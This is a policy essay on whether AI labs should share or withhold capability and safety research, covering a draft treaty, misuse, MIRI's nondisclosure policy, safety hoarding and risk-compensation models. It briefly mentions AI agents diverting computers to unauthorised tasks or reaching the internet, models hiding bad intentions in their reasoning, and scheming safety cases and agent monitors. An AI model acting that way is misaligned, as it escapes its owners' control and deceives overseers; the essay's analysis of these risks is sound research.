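If labs share fewer capability insights, each has to discover more for itself, and dangerous systems should arrive later. Bostrom expected safety researchers to share most of their work in any case, so more openness across the field would mainly speed up other research. Closing only capability research should therefore slow capabilities more than safety work, giving safety researchers more time. Governments and other institutions would also have longer to prepare.

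He still rated this among the weaker effects of openness, because he expected a small increase in openness to change the speed of progress only modestly. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and he was considering small changes from that level of openness. His estimate doesn't cover how much the field would slow if every lab closed at once.

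Delay also has downsides. Bostrom points out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so anyone who prioritizes people alive today and expects advanced AI to save lives should want it sooner. Advanced AI might also remove other threats to humanity, such as engineered pathogens.

A more common objection is that somebody else will find the same idea within months. How much this matters depends on the idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, reports that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, cut it 7.2-fold, which is around two years of progress in one step. At the same rate, a trick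 that saves 5% of the computing equals about 17 days of progress.

Keeping the small trick secret therefore delays other labs by 17 days at most. Keeping something like the transformer secret could delay them by nearly two years, but only if they never find it. If they find it after six months, they catch up at once, and a dangerous system that they would have finished three years later may still arrive on the same date. Some delay would remain if they needed the idea to make later discoveries, but probably no more than six months.

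Rediscovery is easy to confuse with copying. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 in 2019 to show that OpenAI gained nothing by withholding the weights. But OpenAI had already described the model in a paper, so the replication showed how quickly outsiders can follow a published method, which is weak evidence of how quickly they would have invented it.

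One lab also probably cannot slow the field by itself. Suppose five labs each produce a fifth of the new algorithmic ideas, and one stops publishing. Even if nobody rediscovers its ideas, the other four lose only a fifth of the supply, so a year's worth of algorithmic progress takes them 15 months. If growth in computing power accounts for half of all progress, as in the illustrative figures from Anthropic's safety policy, a year's worth of total progress takes them a little over 13 months. The lab that stopped publishing isn't delayed, because it still reads everyone else's papers. If it is one of the labs likely to build a dangerous system, withholding its research may not delay the first such system.

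Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" and ignore the excuse that another group will publish anyway. This is a good way to choose a norm, and a lab that others imitate may help to establish one. But if the other four labs keep publishing, a lab that stays silent alone gains only about a month.

If all five labs stopped publishing for their own commercial reasons, the effect would be larger. They would duplicate one another's work, and small newcomers would struggle most. Bostrom notes that when every developer has to make every discovery itself, a group's chance of winning grows faster than its size. Field-wide secrecy could slow research while concentrating it in the largest companies. The secrecy would also be fragile, because any of the five could start publishing again or lose its researchers to the others.

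### Closure by agreement

MIRI's draft treaty would make the restriction binding. It addresses a danger that closure alone does not, because a closed lab can continue any research it keeps secret. Scher and colleagues want to stop the most dangerous research, possibly for decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that holds its own members, and eventually everyone else, to the same limits.

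The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the limits hard to verify. It covers these kinds of work:

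- training methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for spreading training across many sites, or for getting around the limits on its scale
- better designs for AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them

An international technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if they let the body review it. Governments would have to prevent prohibited work and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal, and the draft encourages it.

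Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider them necessary here because a limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22 a little over four years from now. That few operations would escape the draft's monitoring, and 16 H100s could perform them in about a week. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it worked. They also worry that another leap like the transformer might come with little warning, and that other approaches to AI might need far less computing than today's.

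Proposals of this kind began to include research restrictions relatively late. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sought a worldwide moratorium through a limit on computing. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the research restrictions and gives the same reason, that better algorithms and hardware make it easier to train a potentially lethal AI.

The United States already has some of the necessary law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private company. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. A 1979 case about a magazine's plan to reveal the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb might have settled it, but the government dropped the case. Scientists have also restrained themselves, as when biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to voluntary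 guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

AI research will probably be hard to police. The line between a useful application and a general advance is blurry, and it has already moved between drafts. An earlier draft, *Article VIII* on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, restricted any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make AI more capable or more efficient to develop or use. Inspectors also can't count ideas the way they count chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, though a secret would be hard to keep among that many.

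A partial agreement would achieve much less. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach the American level in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would therefore sanction countries that refused to comply and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. This is the last step of the 2017 plan, in which somebody stops everyone else, except that governments would carry it out. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

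Supporters of the treaty make the strongest version of the case for slowing the field. They want no lab to race at all, so a frontier company cannot use their argument to defend keeping its insights secret while it trains the next model.

### Keeping knowledge from malicious users

When OpenAI delayed GPT-2, researchers who favoured immediate release often borrowed their arguments from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker, waits a few weeks and then publishes, so that everyone can protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that this reasoning often does not work for AI research.

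Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders because they can usually repair it within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. Nuclear engineering is an extreme case, since the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

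Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often resemble the lock problem, because it exploits the way people live and work. In 2019, criminals used generated speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. The attack exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but only if somebody is willing to monitor private calls and tolerate false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases.

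The effect of publishing research depends heavily on who reads it. Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to use the research but not enough to have discovered it without help. Different kinds of release also help different people. Model weights are most useful to those who cannot afford training, code to those with less skill, and scientific insights to those who were almost able to find them themselves.

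Misuse is a stronger reason to withhold weights than to close research, because a fraudster can do little with a paper on efficient training. The paper might still help him indirectly if an open developer uses it to build a better model and releases the weights. By Epoch AI's figures, the best open models are only about four months behind the closed ones, so this may not take long.

Advocates of closure worry most about published research reaching careless developers, rather than criminals. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that their framework also applies to negligent users. If it does, publishing an insight may make little difference to the two or three leading labs, which could probably find it themselves, and much more to the group just behind them. An insight that only a handful of people in the world could have had would help everyone else.

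The best objection to closure is that defenders need to know what threats are coming. Shevlane and Dafoe answered that the defenders were often large technology companies, which were well placed to make the same discoveries. Their examples date from when the main worries were fake news and fake voices, and software has since become a more serious target. When an AI model can find old flaws in common programs, as Anthropic's Mythos did, the comparison with computer security looks better than it did in 2020. But defenders need only the list of flaws, and perhaps access to the model, to repair their programs, not knowledge of how Anthropic trained it.

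Shevlane and Dafoe weighed only the effects on security. They left out the general benefits of open science and acknowledged that openness also lets outsiders see what labs are working on and hold them to account.

### Room to think

In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a particular expected benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent organisation in the field to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's experiment would at least produce data about the consequences of such a step.

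MIRI was looking for a new foundation for AI that people could understand and align more easily than systems trained by today's methods. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018), who ran MIRI, worried that success might also make AI more powerful, although that was not the aim. He compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation without speeding it up, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the development of machine learning, which can. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make.

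Soares reported that this uncertainty made many of the researchers, himself included, shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. He thought those ideas might include most of the deep insights they were looking for. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, people reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Under the new policy, researchers could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share.

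Soares also had more ordinary reasons for closure. Writing for outsiders took time, and he doubted they would gain much from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with intuitions about electromagnetism. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced those intuitions to a few equations.

The evidence that privacy helps researchers think more freely consists of their own reports from private sessions they had chosen to hold. Nobody compared the ideas from these sessions with those from open ones. The effect is still plausible, since many people find it harder to think aloud in front of an audience. But it requires only a private place to work and time to reflect before publishing, not permanent secrecy.

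Critics objected that the policy would hurt the wider field. Students who might join MIRI in five years would have little new work to learn from, and outsiders working on similar problems might repeat what MIRI had already done. Soares had anticipated much of this. He expected trouble attracting and judging recruits, less useful feedback, difficulty raising money and the daily nuisance of keeping secrets, and he called these drawbacks substantial. He worried less about failing to help researchers elsewhere, because few of them seemed to be using MIRI's ideas. The policy also allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined after an internship at OpenAI, kept his own research public by default with MIRI's agreement.

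Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the main programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He did not blame secrecy, and a lack of money doesn't seem to have been the problem, since MIRI reported more than $6 million in donations and grants that year.

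The data Clark had hoped for turned out to be limited, because an open programme might have failed in the same way and there was no comparable open group working on the same idea. But secrecy made the failure less useful, because outsiders could not examine the work to see which of Soares's three explanations was right, or try to fix it. MIRI later scaled back its alignment research. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), it was hiring for communications and for the technical governance team, which later drafted the treaty.

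Part of Soares's reasoning may also have weakened with time. He wrote that if deep learning was already close to AGI, theoretical alignment work would have less chance to influence capabilities before AGI arrived, and would mainly be valuable for its direct use in safety. He wanted a policy that would also be safe if AGI was far off. Frontier companies that expect to build AGI within a few years have less reason to worry about an alignment theory that might help capability researchers in ten years.

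### Paying for research

A simpler reason for secrecy is that research costs money. If a lab spends heavily on a new training method and competitors copy it for free, the lab may not recover the expense. Bostrom draws on a long tradition in economics that treats this as a trade-off. Once an idea exists, society gains most if everyone can use it, but inventors who cannot profit from exclusive use of their ideas may invest less in finding new ones.

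Several incentives to do research would survive even in a completely open field. A company has to do original research to understand other people's. Competitors need time and effort to copy an idea, so the inventor has a head start. A company may also own something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads. For example, a mining company with inaccessible ore gains from a new extraction method even if its rivals can use it too. Open publication also helps a company recruit.

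Frontier labs' data centres, data and customers are assets of this kind. A competitor that reads about a new training method still needs enough chips to use it. This suggests that keeping ideas secret matters less to a large lab's income than keeping weights secret, since others who had the weights could offer the same product without paying to train it. A smaller lab with better ideas and fewer chips has more to lose from publishing than a large one.

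Bostrom found no general answer to whether openness speeds up research. Requiring every company to publish might reduce investment, but it would also keep companies from duplicating one another's work. He thought a single developer who chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, at least in basic research, but he assumed that the developer would otherwise have spent the income lost through openness on something unrelated to AI. A frontier company would more likely have spent it on chips and researchers, so its openness might not have the same effect.

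The argument that closure raises income complicates the case for closure as a way to slow the field. If secrecy raises the money available for research, companies will spend much of it on making AI more capable. Closed labs could then advance faster than open ones, even though each shares less. Anyone who claims that closure gives the world more time has to explain why the delay to rivals outweighs the effect of the extra research.

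The income that secrecy protects can also fund safety research. Companies differ in how much of it they spend this way, and a lab that defends secrecy on these grounds should be able to show how it spent the money.

### Which reasons extend to safety work

Wanting to slow the field is a reason to withhold safety work only if that work also makes AI more capable. Delay is meant to give safety research time to catch up, and hiding its results would waste that time. Lifting the treaty's restrictions may also depend on such research, since one suggested condition is that the alignment field has been solving its problems for years.

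Fear of malicious use justifies withholding some safety work, because attackers can use certain defensive tools to improve their attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to generate fake news so they could study how to detect it. When the team filtered Grover's articles with a detector, the articles that passed were harder to detect until the team trained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way. This is a reason to be careful with working detectors, but it doesn't apply to most research on how to make a model behave as its developers intend.

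MIRI's desire for room to think is a reason to keep alignment ideas private as much as capability insights, since MIRI was closing its alignment research. This reason is strongest while an idea is new and nobody knows where it leads. Once researchers have examined a safety technique and found that it would do little for capabilities, they no longer need the privacy. Soares himself wrote that MIRI should distribute discoveries like interval arithmetic as widely as possible.

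Commercial reasons can justify withholding almost any safety work that attracts customers, including the methods that other labs most need. A technique that makes a model more reliable can win customers whether or not it makes the model more powerful, and a company may earn more by keeping it from competitors.

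## Withholding safety techniques from rival labs

A safety technique is a method mainly useful for making an AI system behave as its developers intend, or for detecting when it does not. Bostrom wrote that openness about such techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it does not spill over too much into other forms of openness. He wanted developers to share what they learn about risks and control methods, and to let outside researchers contribute if that would not disclose too much sensitive information.

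The case for withholding a safety technique depends almost entirely on the proviso. If a lab could explain the technique without helping anyone build a stronger system, it would have only commercial reasons to keep it secret. Often it can't. The capability gain that others get from a safety disclosure is called spillover. Bostrom did not specify how much spillover is too much, and the best-known alignment method had a good deal of it.

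### From alignment method to chatbot

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback as a step towards alignment. People can often recognise good behaviour even though nobody can write a formula for it. When labs later applied the method to language models, they had people compare several answers to the same question and choose the best. They trained a second model to predict these choices, then adjusted the first model until its answers scored well with the second.

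A language model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Training on human feedback helped turn such models into chatbots that follow instructions. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that because users prefer smarter models, training a model to satisfy them on general tasks such as summarising and writing code can amount to making it more intelligent. Human feedback also advanced capabilities indirectly, because chatbots brought in revenue and investment that labs could spend on stronger models.

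Christiano reviewed the method's effects in 2023 and stood by his decision to work on it. The effects are hard to assess, mainly because they depend on what companies would have done otherwise. Companies could already train a model on good answers written by people, which works fairly well, and they had strong commercial reasons to look for something better. If they would have found human feedback a year later, publishing it brought the chatbot boom forward by a year at most. In return, safety researchers had a working method to study and criticise, and labs could train their models to refuse dangerous requests.

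Scalable oversight raises the same problem. It aims to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided, for example by having one model look for mistakes in another's answer. Safety researchers want this because a model trained on human approval may learn to produce work that merely looks right. But a lab that wants its model to prove theorems or write large programs also needs a reliable way to score work its staff can't check. Better scoring improves training, so labs have a commercial reason not to publish their best methods.

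Some spillover may be unavoidable. *When is AI safety research harmful* discusses systems that learn human preferences from examples, which may need a very good model of human psychology. Building that model could require substantial advances in AI capabilities.

### How to judge spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety researchers measure both how much a method improves some aspect of safety, such as resistance to inputs designed to fool the model, and whether it improves general abilities, using tests such as recognising images or playing Atari games. If both improve, the safety gain may be no more than any smarter model would have shown by default. The clearest successes improve safety and leave general ability roughly unchanged.

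Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked example is anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input or a system's behaviour is unusual. More accurate image classifiers also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could raise the safety score by building a more accurate classifier. But some methods improved detection without much gain in accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika divided truthfulness in a similar way. Making a model more accurate also makes it more capable, so they advised researchers to work on honesty and on calibration, which means a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

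A lab could run this test on a technique before deciding whether to publish it. The published example is from 2022 and uses image classifiers, so it is weak evidence about methods for training today's AI agents. The test also doesn't cover the financial route, because a technique might leave every test score unchanged and still turn an unreliable prototype into a product that earns billions.

Researchers can use the test to choose which work to do, but a lab deciding whether to publish already has the technique. It needs to compare the safety its rivals would gain with the time they would save. Suppose a technique would cut a rival's risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, as in the earlier example of three labs, and would also save 5% of training compute, which is worth about 17 days of progress. Withholding it is better only if other people could use those 17 days to cut the rival's risk by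 more than eight percentage points, which is very unlikely. If the technique saved as much compute as the transformer did, publishing it could save rivals nearly two years, and the lab would have a serious case for withholding it.

Bostrom's "too much" therefore means, roughly, that the time lost to spillover could have done more for safety than the technique does. Most safety techniques probably have far less spillover than that, though a lab may not be able to tell in advance, as the history of human feedback shows.

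Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked a similar question about states, mainly the United States and China. They considered whether joint safety research would advance AI in general, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judged verification and shared protocols less risky than the other two areas they examined, shared infrastructure and evaluations.

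Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing a training run used. Since it mostly confirms what one side has already declared, it rarely makes anyone's models stronger, though an inspector in a data centre might learn about the hardware and its vulnerabilities. Protocols are written versions of procedures that all sides already understand, but shared computers and software can be used for almost anything, including training more dangerous models.

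The ranking covers only part of the dispute between labs, because Bucknall and colleagues did not rate methods for training aligned models. They mention human feedback as a safety technique that also improves performance. They also describe a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidental war.

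The nearest equivalents in AI are probably tools that work from outside a model, such as software that monitors an agent's actions and stops it if it misbehaves. A lab can explain how these work without revealing much about how it trained the model. Techniques that change training are harder to separate from capabilities.

### What labs are known to withhold

Safety hoarding means keeping safety research unpublished for commercial, legal or reputational advantage. It's hard to prove because outsiders don't see the unpublished work and usually have to rely on employees' accounts of why it stayed private.

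Google DeepMind is the best-documented case. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its rules on publishing, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish, and "strategic" papers on generative AI faced an embargo of up to six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers completely, including papers with sensitive information about its Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. It also stopped some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. DeepMind researchers could not always publicise OpenAI's weaknesses, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI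 research for competitive advantage*.

One scientist called a ban on publishing a "career killer", and some scientists quit because of the rules. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed after its 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI research group.

These rules fit ordinary trade secrecy better than research closure as Yudkowsky defined it. A paper that shows Gemini performing badly does little to help anyone build a stronger AI, and a paper on another company's vulnerability might help that company fix it. DeepMind seems to have aimed the embargo mainly at commercially valuable research, so it's unclear how many safety techniques it delayed. Six months would be a long delay for any such technique, because at the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2024, the lead among AI models would typically change hands three or four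 times before rivals could read the paper.

The evidence about OpenAI is more anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of its safety work remained unpublished. Around the same time, an outside researcher asked current and former staff about publication. A former policy researcher said that the hurdles to publishing had increased and that it was much harder to publish work about a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee recalled that members of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, had been mostly free to publish. OpenAI had disbanded the team by then, so this account may be out of date. The same former employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally between labs anyway.

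The same researcher heard a more favorable account of Anthropic. A prominent employee said in late 2023 that the company would publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. In 2025, another said researchers were generally very free to publish, although teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Current employees may describe a company too kindly and former employees too harshly, and two or three people are too few to represent a whole lab.

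Labs probably leave most safety work unpublished for innocent reasons. A paper takes weeks to write, and many results are too small to justify the time. Labs also have good reason to withhold ways of defeating a model's safeguards, because criminals could use them immediately. The existence of unpublished safety research therefore does not by itself show that a lab is hoarding it.

Even when a lab withholds research for innocent reasons, teams at other labs and universities may spend money and computing power on problems it has already solved. The waste may be smaller than it looks, since an outside team that repeats the work can publish it and may also find that a result does not hold in a different model.

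A lab may also have less innocent reasons to withhold safety research. It may want to advertise its models as the safest, or fear that a paper on a new danger will attract regulators. It could also keep a technique secret until governments require that level of safety, so that only its own models comply. Its rivals would then operate without the technique until the law took effect, though they would be safer if they could use it from the start. Someone who trusts the lab might still welcome this plan, because the law would eventually force its less careful rivals to stop.

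Requiring labs to publish all safety research might make things worse, because labs could do less of it or relabel it as capability research, which is easy when a technique serves both purposes. It is probably easier to influence whether labs publish through the incentives they already have.

### Why a lab might gain by sharing

One of those incentives is fear of other labs' accidents. A disaster at one company could bring lawsuits, hostile regulation and a loss of public trust for the whole industry, and the worst kind would kill everyone, including the employees of every lab. Suppose a rival's disaster would cost a lab $100 billion, and giving the rival a safety technique would reduce the chance of it by eight percentage points. Sharing the technique would then save the lab an expected $8 billion, so the lab gains by sharing it unless exclusive use is worth more.

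Labs often have an incentive, however, to withhold techniques that prevent everyday failures. If a rival's chatbot invents legal cases or deletes a customer's files, the customer may switch to the lab that knows how to prevent this. Customers have good reason to pay for a reliable product but little reason to pay more for one that is slightly less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because they bear almost none of that risk and share it whichever company they choose. A lab can therefore expect to earn far more from a secret method for preventing everyday mistakes than from one that only prevents catastrophes.

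Many methods make AI systems both safer and more commercially valuable. An AI agent that diverts its owner's computers to an unauthorised task wastes money, and the same behaviour in a more capable system could be the start of a loss of control. Techniques that prevent this behaviour are commercially valuable because they avoid the waste, and rivals need them to keep control of their own systems. Among the techniques that would make the world safer if shared, these are the ones a lab is most likely to withhold.

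Sharing also helps a lab find out whether its own technique works. Bostrom thought developers could deceive themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its capabilities, because they get more objective feedback on what it can do. Outsiders are less likely to share their optimism. Independent researchers may also care more than the developer does about safety, which benefits everyone, and less about performance. Bostrom noted that the opposite might be true for an exceptionally conscientious group, whose outside helpers could be less careful than its own members.

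DeepMind has opened some of its safety work to this kind of criticism. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of the company's argument that a model cannot scheme, or secretly pursue its own goals. A safety case is meant to show, with evidence, that the risk of harm is acceptably low. Google DeepMind (2025) also lists Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside organisations that test its models. An outside review may improve a lab's safety work without giving rivals a technique they can use, but it is still some evidence that the 2025 rules did not close DeepMind's safety research altogether.

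Labs have also published methods that rivals could adopt. Anthropic described constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. OpenAI warned that training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning may teach it to hide them, and researchers from several organisations soon issued a joint warning. DeepMind published more than a hundred pages on its approach to AGI safety. In October 2026, OpenAI described the isolated training environment it had built after its agents reached the internet. OpenAI surely also wanted to reassure the public, but competitors can still copy the precautions.

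Constitutional AI shows that labs sometimes publish safety techniques that will obviously help their rivals. The method replaces some human feedback with feedback from a model, which makes training cheaper for everyone. Anthropic may have decided that the benefit to safety outweighed the help to rivals, or that the paper would help it recruit. Published methods show that competition doesn't make sharing impossible, but they don't show how much labs withhold.

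Competition may still make labs less likely to share safety techniques. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. A lab that places more value on finishing first has more to lose by helping a rival, and can more easily persuade itself that the rival will never have an accident.

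### When rivals spend safety on speed

A lab that gets a better safety technique may take more risks, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. If labs behave this way, sharing a safety technique will reduce the risk by less than it otherwise would, and could increase it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a mathematical model of two states competing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state's technical knowledge grows by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In every period, each state either deploys the technology or waits to understand it better. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, which improves its chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would harm both. It can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

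A safety improvement then makes any given version less dangerous, but it also tempts the states to deploy a more powerful version or to deploy sooner. The second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab can release a modest system with a 2% risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 10% risk, and chooses the modest one because 10% is more than it will accept.

| Effect of the shared technique | Modest system | Powerful system | The lab's choice | Change in risk |
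|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 2% | 10% | modest | – |
| Risks fall by half | 1% | 5% | powerful | up from 2% to 5% |
| Risks fall to a fifth | 0.4% | 2% | powerful | none |
| Risks fall to a tenth | 0.2% | 1% | powerful | down from 2% to 1% |

The table assumes that the lab would accept a 5% risk to have the powerful system. A mediocre technique then raises the lab's risk by leading it to switch to that system, while a very good one makes the lab both safer and more powerful. A lab that was already releasing the powerful system has no stronger version to switch to, so even the mediocre technique cuts its risk from 10% to 5%.

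Stafford and colleagues reached a more general version of the same result. Risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of a safety improvement when the competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest version. Once the technology passes a certain threshold of safety, any further improvement reduces total risk. The threshold depends on enmity, meaning how badly each side wants to prevent the other from winning. It is lower for bitter enemies, because they are already willing to take extreme risks and have less caution left to give up.

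Sharing a safety technique with an enemy may therefore do more good than sharing it with a friendly competitor. If a rival will deploy its most dangerous system anyway, it is better for that rival to have the best available protection. Enmity itself never reduces the chance of disaster in this model and can increase it.

In the model, a state that is slightly behind and fears defeat is likely to cut corners, because a reckless deployment is its only chance to win. If it catches up, the shared risk falls. A state that is far behind has little chance of winning and waits, as does one that only moderately dislikes its rival. A small experiment gives this part of the model some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour influenced unsafe choices. However, these findings came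 from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered, and unsafe choices endangered mainly the player who made them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, the firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A safety technique that lowered the risk could in principle remove their reason to slow down. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, so secrecy also encourages speed.

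It is unclear which conditions apply to the frontier labs, which sell powerful systems but also hold some back. A better safety technique would presumably let Anthropic end its November pause on releases sooner. This is risk compensation, and Anthropic has more or less said it would do this. Whether it would be harmful depends on whether the technique makes the released models as safe as Anthropic thinks. A lab that overestimates a shared technique could take on more risk without realising it.

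Enmity among American labs is probably moderate. Their executives compete fiercely, but most would not see a competitor's success as a catastrophe. In the model, this makes them less inclined to gamble and more likely to offset part of a safety improvement by going faster. The United States and China are closer to high enmity, where even a modest safety improvement may reduce total risk.

These models do not make a strong general case for secrecy. If rivals would waste a mediocre technique, the lab that discovered it might waste it too. Rivals may also have other reasons to be careful, such as insurance, regulation or their own employees, that remain when a technique becomes available. The models do show that a lab should be frank about how well its technique works, because rivals who believe an exaggerated claim will take extra risks, counting on safety they do not have.

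GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore a related thought experiment. In it, researchers discover how to align many, but not all, AI systems with little loss of performance, and tell every relevant company and government. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical research alone may not be enough, and that people also need to think strategically about how to deploy and govern it.

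Labs could make sharing conditional. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a pact in which the lagging country agrees not to develop a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself because a side that breaks it loses its benefits. When the rewards for finishing first are high, however, the pact works only if the gap between the countries is neither too wide nor too narrow. Labs within seven weeks of one another may be too close, since each might think it could win the race.

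A publication can also reveal a lab's progress. A technique for controlling agents that work unattended for a month implies that the lab has, or expects to have, such agents. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. For instance, a lab that learns it is nearly level with the leader may hurry, while one that learns it is comfortably ahead may slow down. This spillover is separate from any help in building stronger models, and a lab can reduce it by omitting details about the system on which it developed the technique.

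Some rivals may not use the technique. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that financial incentives may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing safety research, while cautious labs accept the cost. If so, expensive techniques could slow the cautious labs and help the reckless ones get ahead. This is a good reason to look for cheap techniques but a weak reason to withhold them, because a lab that has to invent a technique itself is even less likely to use it.

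### One flaw in every lab

If every lab relies on the same safety technique, a flaw in it could make all their systems fail together. Bostrom raised this worry in response to the hope that many AI systems of similar strength would keep one another in check. Systems built from the same template might all have the same flaw, and open development makes it easier for labs to use the same code and methods.

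How much this matters depends on whether the remaining systems can contain one that fails. In the three-lab example, each lab has a 2% risk of failure if it uses the technique and 10% if it does not. The table compares a world in which any one failure causes catastrophe with one in which catastrophe happens only if all three systems fail.

| Situation | Any failure is fatal | Fatal only if all three fail |
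|---|---|---|
| One lab withholds the technique; failures are independent | 20.6% | 0.02% |
| All use it; failures are independent | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| All use it; every failure comes from the same flaw | 2% | 2% |

If one lab's failure is enough to kill everyone, even when the other two labs' systems are sound, a shared flaw reduces the total risk from 5.9% to 2%, because the labs fail together rather than separately. In that case, labs should share a technique that makes each of them safer, even if they would all inherit its weaknesses.

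When sound systems can contain a failed one, sharing is much more dangerous. Secrecy leaves two of the labs with more dangerous systems, but the chance of catastrophe is only 0.02% because it requires three unrelated failures. Sharing a technique whose flaws affect every lab in the same way raises that chance to 2%. The technique would still be worth sharing if its flaws affected each lab differently, as the middle row shows.

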